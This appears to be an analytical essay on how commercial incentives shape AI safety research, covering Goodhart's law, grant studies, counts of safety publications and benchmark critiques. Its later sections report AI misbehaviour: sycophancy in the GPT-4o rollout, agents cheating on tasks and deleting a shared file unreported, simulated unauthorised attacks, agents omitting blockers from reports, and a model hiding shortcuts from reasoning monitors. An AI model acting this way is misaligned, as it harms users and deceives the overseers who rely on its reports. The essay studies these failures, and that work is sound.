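Some evidence from ordinary businesses fits the model. Among makers of electronic components, difficulty in measuring an individual's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that strong short-term rewards would lead these managers to neglect the long-term value of a business they don't own.

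Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. A factory worker on piece rates, for example, can often trade quality for speed within a single task. Similarly, someone training a chatbot can't leave its honesty to a colleague in another department.

### Hiring, promotion and beliefs

The worked example takes the researcher's interests as given, but a company also chooses whom to hire. Suppose it recruits people who care half as much about long-horizon research, so that the second condition becomes e₂ + g·e₁ = 0.5. With g at 0.5, e₂ is then zero even without a bonus. An outsider who examined only the pay scheme would see no problem.

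Promotion can have a more lasting effect than a bonus, because people promoted for product results eventually become the managers who decide which proposals get computing time. The model also assumes that the researcher divides her own time. If her manager chooses the projects, the manager's incentives matter more, and paying the researcher a flat salary may do little to protect safety work that is hard to measure.

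The model also doesn't allow for changes in what people believe. A researcher who spends years trying to improve user ratings may come to believe that alignment means high ratings. Management researchers call this surrogation. It would be hard to detect in interviews, because the researcher would sincerely say that nobody had pressured her. But people also abandon research directions for good reasons, such as discovering that an idea doesn't work, so a fall in e₂ alone doesn't show that incentives caused it.

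### Goodhart's law

The multitask model assumes that more effort on the measured task produces more of what the company wants. Goodhart's law concerns measures for which this stops being true. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls how central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by targeting the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

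The original relationship can be real. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales might predict weddings and, later, births. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying.

A measure that degrades under pressure is different from one that was poor to begin with. User ratings contain very little information about progress on supervising future models, even when nobody tries to raise them. They may measure everyday helpfulness reasonably well until the company trains models to score higher and staff work toward the same goal, after which flattery can also raise the ratings, as happened with GPT-4o. A company can respond to a poor measure by not judging the work by it. If a measure degrades under pressure, the company can keep a second one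 that it doesn't use to train models or set pay.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The laboratory examples here are illustrations:

- **Regressional:** the measure contains noise, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest. A company that promotes the researcher with the best quarter will usually find her next quarter less impressive. No inexact measure can avoid this.
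- **Extremal:** the relationship holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Slightly warmer answers may be better, while extremely warm ones are sycophantic.
- **Causal:** changing the measure doesn't change the thing that made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers that also tend to be long. A reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.
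- **Adversarial:** people with aims of their own exploit the measure. A team that chooses which tests to report can choose the ones its model passes.

The damage from this depends partly on how often the measure is badly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case. It writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, and G has three times the variance of ξ. Among projects that score above some very high threshold m, the average value of G is then about ¾m. The scores overstate the projects' value and become almost useless for ranking projects within this top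 group, but raising the threshold still selects projects that are better on average.

If huge errors are much more common than huge successes, most of the top-ranked results are errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting harder on the measure drives the goal towards its minimum. They suggest studying how common extreme errors are in real applications, which would help a company decide how hard it can safely optimize a metric.

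Making the product metric more accurate can worsen the multitask problem, because the employer then has more reason to attach a strong bonus to it. If g is positive, a stronger bonus draws more effort away from long-horizon research. A laboratory could therefore solve the Goodhart problem in its user ratings and end up doing less work on the failures that users can't see.

### How funding terms change what scientists study

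Some of the best field evidence comes from American biology. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, to support three projects. Reviewers liked two and urged him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and it won him a share of a Nobel prize in 2007. He later wrote that his funding would have ended if he hadn't produced good data in time. Scientists whose similar gambles failed are much less likely to be remembered, so his case can't show whether such gambles usually succeed.

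In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for more systematic evidence by studying scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI typically supports a scientist for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets the scientist change projects freely. If it decides not to renew, it provides two more years of funding while the scientist looks for other money. A standard NIH grant funds a specified project for three to five years and is much less likely to be renewed after a failure.

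The comparison group was NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues weighted this group to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointments, then compared how each group's output changed. The main analysis covered 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All publications | 39% more |
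| Publications among the 5% most cited | 55% more |
| Publications among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Publications cited less than any of the scientist's earlier work | 35% more |

The increase in failures matters because choosing better scientists alone would not obviously produce more flops as well as more hits. HHMI scientists also changed topics more. The subject keywords of their earlier and later papers overlapped about 10% less than in the comparison group.

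HHMI did not choose scientists at random, though, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The study therefore can't fully separate the effects of patience and freedom from those of money. This objection weakens the publication counts more than it weakens the evidence that the scientists changed direction.

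The benefits also took four or five years to appear, and the two groups' output was similar for about the first three. A company that tried similar terms and assessed them after two years might conclude that they didn't work.

Unlike the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, HHMI's terms include a serious test of performance, but it comes later. About 16% of the scientists lost their appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, which also gave more weight to recent achievements. This fits a theory by Gustavo Manso, one of Azoulay's coauthors, that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. Azoulay and colleagues also cite Lerner and Wulf's study of the heads of corporate research laboratories. More deferred pay was associated with more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives were not. Corporate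 laboratories are closer to an AI company than HHMI is, but the finding is a correlation.

Funders may also discourage risky work when they decide what to renew. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, analysed more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how much a project differed from the scientist's earlier work and how much it differed from other work in the field. By all four measures, riskier grants were renewed markedly less often, after allowing for differences between scientists, institutions and grants. The gap was larger for new investigators. If AI companies behave similarly, junior researchers would have the most reason to avoid unusual safety questions.

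Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found in *Choose Your Moments* that scientists prefer to fund projects that reviewers disagree about, and that this preference is stronger among those who know the subject best. Taking experts' preferences into account would change about 10% of marginal funding decisions. The preference weakened when budgets were tight but didn't disappear. A laboratory that ranks proposals by their average score could therefore reject projects that its own experts would have chosen.

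Longer and larger grants don't necessarily lead scientists to new work. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) asked researchers how they would use a hypothetical grant of random size, lasting between two and ten years. They picked the two most important changes from a list of five. Of 4,175 responses, 53% included pursuing riskier projects, but 61% included expanding existing ones. Random choices would have given 40% for each.

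Scientists also appear hard to redirect, which makes it less likely that a modest bonus would quickly draw most researchers out of a field. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction required substantial funding. An earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of such a change at four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. However, a company can reassign its staff, whereas university scientists can ignore an offer. If changing fields is as costly for alignment researchers, a company that moves them to product work for a few years may find it expensive to rebuild its long-horizon research.

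## What AI companies publish and what their safety benchmarks measure

If product incentives narrow what safety researchers study, their publications should show some of that narrowing. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers of technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted each paper into the one topic that fitted it best.

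| Topic | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | Training on people's judgements, including of answers they struggle to assess | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Preventing failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | 11% |
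| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing a tendency to acquire resources or influence | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Getting models to report their information and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Finding alternatives to today's methods that are easier to prove safe | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Building simple models with a deliberate fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it | 1 | 1% |
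| Multi-agent safety | Preventing harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company would gain from researching each topic, in reputation, in meeting regulations, and in more useful models. They saw a strong incentive to research human feedback because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. They saw little incentive to research model organisms, which don't improve the product and may alarm the public. Demonstrating a danger in its own laboratory may also make a company easier to sue for negligence.

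The count is a single total for the whole period, so it shows no trend. Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside funding. They thought companies would probably do more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

The largest topic mixes RLHF, which companies already use, with speculative ideas such as having AI systems debate each other. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the techniques that would produce useful results sooner. The 39% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much long-horizon research the companies were doing.

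Interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well. Its benefits to the product are indirect and most customers would never notice them, yet it accounts for almost a quarter of the papers. Anthropic wrote most of these, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain its interest in interpretability better than its incentives.

### A larger count

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search and a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

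For most of the analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got half the credit. By this measure, about one in six of the companies' generative-AI papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with about one in eight at the universities. The companies and universities studied different safety topics, however.

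A language model sorted the safety papers into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment before deployment, risks after deployment, ethics and bias, safety of AI agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security. The companies' work focused on testing and alignment, and both grew quickly over the period. Their interest in bias faded. They did little research on policy or risks after deployment throughout, and research on the safety of agents was absent.

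AI companies seem to have published less research of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest decline at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues link this to competition and to DeepMind's growing responsibility for the Gemini product.

They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk areas. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
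|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All generative-AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

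Together these areas made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Those are shares of all generative-AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they look worse than they are. Leaving aside copyright, which had only five papers in total, companies came closest to matching the universities on accuracy, which customers notice immediately. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. A company that measures how long its users stay has an obvious reason not to publish on either topic.

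Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but also a philosophy of prioritizing unlikely catastrophes over everyday harm. The second explanation is almost the opposite of the worry that product work crowds out research on future systems. Both complaints could be justified. A company might neglect speculative research because it doesn't help the product, and avoid publishing on the product's present harms because the results could appear in a lawsuit. That would leave papers on training and testing models, which do dominate both counts.

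### Why a topic might look neglected

There may also be little research on a topic because researchers doubt that it will work. One example is agent foundations, a part of safety by design that attempts to define ideas such as "agency" mathematically. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that doesn't sell a chatbot, was long one of the main supporters of this work. According to Delaney and colleagues, the institute moved away from agent foundations because it had become pessimistic about getting results in time.

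The universities provide a rough comparison. If commercial incentives alone explained the gaps, one might expect a bigger difference than 4% against 6%. But the similar figures could have quite different causes, because academics lack the companies' records of how people use deployed models.

Neither count covers unpublished work, and this omission probably affects some topics more than others. Publishing a defence against hostile inputs can help attackers get around it, so Delaney and colleagues think companies may do more robustness research than they publish. Some departing staff have described limits on what they could publish. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, although these contain a lot of safety testing.

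The search rules can also miss published work. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, but DeepMind had a team studying interactions between AI systems and had published a set of tests called Melting Pot. The count excluded those papers for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title without the right keywords.

Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. Strauss and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting citations, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. But their data had no citation count for the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which had about 13,000 citations. Including those would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations for all generative-AI research by nearly three-quarters.

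### Benchmarks that mostly track capability

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. If managers judge safety work by benchmark scores, it matters whether the scores rise because of that work or would have risen without it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this across dozens of models. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

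They began by giving each model a capability score. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then:

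capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ·zᵢⱼ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of the time.

Next they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, this is:

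ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones give −100%.

Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

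| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for experiments on supervising strong models | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
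| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could improve its scores on those just by training a larger model. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, though, since a very noisy test would have one too.

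The most convincing example concerns calibration, which means being right as often as one's stated confidence implies. The popular Brier score combines calibration with accuracy. If a model gives the same confidence c to every answer and is right a fraction a of the time, its Brier score on a yes-or-no version of the question "was the answer right?" is:

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score, on which lower is better, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, while one that is 80% confident and right 95% of the time is worse calibrated but scores 0.07. Among chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

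Companies can also use benchmarks in ways their makers did not intend. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, which lack the information needed for an answer, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. It also includes clear versions for comparison, which largely test reading comprehension. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous version and 76.8% for the clear one. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind nonetheless presented results on the clear questions as evidence of safety.

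A property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A patient is better off with a chatbot that gets the dose right, whether safety researchers or a larger computing budget made it accurate. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, but they argue that safety researchers should put extra effort into problems that ordinary progress won't fix.

That advice depends on capability itself causing the improvement. Rich companies can spend more on both computing power and safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Ren and colleagues partly address this by showing that TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was still 69.7% among base models, which haven't been through chat training. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationships can change as companies adopt new training methods. A correlation between rankings also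 can't show whether the best model is safe enough.

Their criticism of scalable oversight goes too far. GPQA was meant to provide hard questions for experiments in which people supervise a model that knows more than they do. Those experiments need to measure how often the supervisors reach the right answer. Research on supervision isn't the same as capability research just because a model's own GPQA score measures capability, which is how Huang and colleagues and Jagadeesh and colleagues both used it.

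More recent evidence from medicine gives another reason to doubt user preference as a safety measure. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and rated the answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. Some models that ranked highly on preference still had substantial rates of clinically meaningful failure. Superficial features of the answers explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than differences in safety did.

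### Automating the work that has a score

Benchmarks now affect which alignment research AI can do, as well as how people judge that research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed and tested training methods, and shared the results.

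For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A rise from 60% to 80% would count as 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this figure across three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so agents couldn't easily succeed by exploiting a single test. In a separate trial, agents that optimised only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalise.

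The agents' top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in most simulated conversations. The comparisons were between versions of the same model, so the gains couldn't come from choosing a more capable one.

Instruction-following got worse under all ten fixes the study reported, by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. The study's capability check missed this because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A product team would probably care about losses of that size, so a company that judged these fixes by product quality might drop some of them.

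Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people had proposed ideas for. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. This is good evidence that agents can search quickly through methods when they have a score to optimise, but weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people.

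Chen and colleagues used a problem only if its benchmarks left room for improvement and had at least 25 examples that a program or model could grade. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some serious failures may appear only when an AI works independently for days, and testing for them would make each experiment much slower.

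### Choosing what to study

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested an earlier step in research, deciding which projects are worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research. One was for a study of whether an AI system could use details of the monitoring software around it to evade control. Two years earlier, Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on that topic.

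Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. At first, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers still felt strongly about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that experts would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

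The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues report that every other model, including some of the strongest at general agent work, scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. It scored 69% on pairs written in response to different research questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

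Fable 5 also did better when it reasoned for longer, scoring 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

The experts' judgments may not be a very reliable standard, though. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the projects to see which were better. A model's judgment could therefore differ from the experts' and be right, but the models' judgments also depended on the order of the proposals, so this probably doesn't explain most of their errors.

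Evidence from outside safety suggests that models have trouble choosing research in general. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models, written from literature available in 2025, with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models proposed many of the right tasks and methods but rarely the specific approaches that people pursued. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected chance of success.

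Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. A company could use the savings to give its researchers more time for questions that have no benchmark, but the multitask model predicts that managers who reward measurable results will spend the savings on more scored work instead.

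## Deployed models in which user approval and good behaviour came apart

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT after it did well in automated tests and a trial with users. Three days after finishing the rollout, the company began to withdraw it because the model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, which makes this the best-documented case of a model that pleased users and behaved badly.

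### The GPT-4o update

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates focused on the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate the result. The April update included the new reward for thumbs-up clicks, as well as changes to how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

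Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average.

| Weight on clicks | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each shift 0.2 of the weight towards what users like, the candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the model learns to flatter when both are made.

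OpenAI evaluated the combined model with automated tests covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also had researchers working on the closely related problems of emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. This supports the argument for embedding safety staff.

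The expert testers, who were experienced model designers, came closest to catching the sycophancy, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for it, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the results of the user trial more than the testers' concerns.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to find the update fairly subtle, so it made no special announcement. The flattery soon became a big story, and several journalists who wanted to cover it contacted Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

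The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, three days later, OpenAI promised to block launches over a model's behaviour. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an extra trial phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback.

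### Why the update looked like a success

OpenAI's trial of the update measured clicks, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the model. The company judged the results good enough to overrule its testers. If it had also used those results to appraise the update's developers on the morning of the launch, they would have earned their bonuses. A colleague who had argued for a delay would have seemed to be holding up an improvement that users liked.

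The same appraisal would have gone badly by Monday, because measures of product quality also include complaints. Users' reactions exposed this fault within days, after the specialists' tests had missed it, which is evidence that product measures have some use for alignment.

The flattery was caught partly because it was so crude. A slightly subtler version might have stayed in ChatGPT for months. A user who is told her business plan is brilliant can't tell from one conversation that the model gives most plans the same praise, so she may well click thumbs-up and come back the next day.

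OpenAI also said it would give long-term user satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback. That should reduce flattery that users get tired of, but it could increase the kind they keep coming back for. The change still relies on user satisfaction, so it can't replace a separate test of whether the model tells users things they don't want to hear.

### Harm to users

Some of the update's effects were more serious than empty praise. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could validate people's doubts, fuel their anger, urge them to act impulsively and reinforce negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. Someone who really had the disorder might have given that answer a thumbs-up.

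Averages can hide harm of this kind. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a mental health crisis and the new model is dangerous for all of them. A trial with 10,000 people would include about ten such users. If all ten clicked thumbs-down, the approval rate would drop by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to notice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one in 1,000 would be half a million people.

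Kashmir Hill later reported in the *New York Times* on people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling", as the headline put it. Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy and OpenAI. Reports like hers are good evidence that some people come to serious harm, but not of how many do. It is also hard to know how much of the harm came from the April update, which was in full use for only a few days, or even from the chatbot, since people who are already unwell may talk to it more.

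OpenAI said that far more people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. It said this use had not been a primary focus and would become a bigger part of its safety work. This explanation is believable, but it only partly excuses the company, which was already researching emotional reliance and still did not test for it before launch.

### Agents that cheat

Customers and safety researchers both want many other faults fixed. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Someone who pays for an agent to repair software doesn't want it to fake the repair, so a company that sells agents has a commercial reason to stop them cheating.

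Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

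| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Both sell agents to programmers, who are likely to notice a faked repair eventually, so the result fits the idea that customers discourage cheating. But Google also sells agents to programmers, and the Gemini models' scores range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so commercial pressure evidently isn't enough to produce an honest agent. The low scores could also be largely due to safety researchers who would have worked on cheating whether or not customers cared, and we can't tell from a ranking which explanation is right.

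In one of Faisal's examples, someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and doesn't report it. The person who made the request gets the space and has no reason to complain. The customer's interest protects people only if whoever rates the work is also harmed by the cheating, or at least hears about it.

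Low scores on ordinary tasks don't guarantee good behaviour on unusual ones. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. It did not prompt any of the models to cheat. It used another model to search the records for cheating and treats its figures as minimums, because that model may have missed some instances.

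In separate simulations, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt without them. GPT-6 Astra is the predecessor of the model that scored 0.8%, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat a low cheating rate as a general measure of good character. People also make the opposite inference, from small-scale cheating to danger, as in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). That inference is safer, because an agent that cheats when little is at stake has already shown that it will cheat.

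### Agents that leave out what went wrong

An agent can also follow the rules and then give a misleading report of its work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

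Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a headline that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and points out that the headline omits what the model is compared with. The starting rate also matters, because a rise from 1% to 2% would be a nuisance, while a rise from 20% to 40% would make the agent's reports nearly worthless.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise six sales reports, but one of the files is missing. The agent summarises the other five and doesn't mention the sixth. A manager who knows the figures well will notice the gap and complain, but one who doesn't may rate the neat, punctual summary higher than an honest one that began with the missing file. The product measure therefore works best for expert users, who need it least. As companies give agents longer tasks in less familiar fields, more of their customers won't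 know enough to notice such gaps.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to address these omissions, because businesses won't rely on an agent whose reports they can't trust. It added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce them. Some omissions remain, and the instructions only tell the model what to report each time it runs, so it may still tend to leave things out when someone uses it without those instructions. OpenAI's late-night change to GPT-4o's instructions had the same limitation, but OpenAI replaced that model the next day.

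### Google's accidental penalty

Testers can still measure the fault when instructions of this kind are used, but a repair can also hide it. Google published an example in October 2026, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to take a shortcut, such as reward hacking. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

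Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

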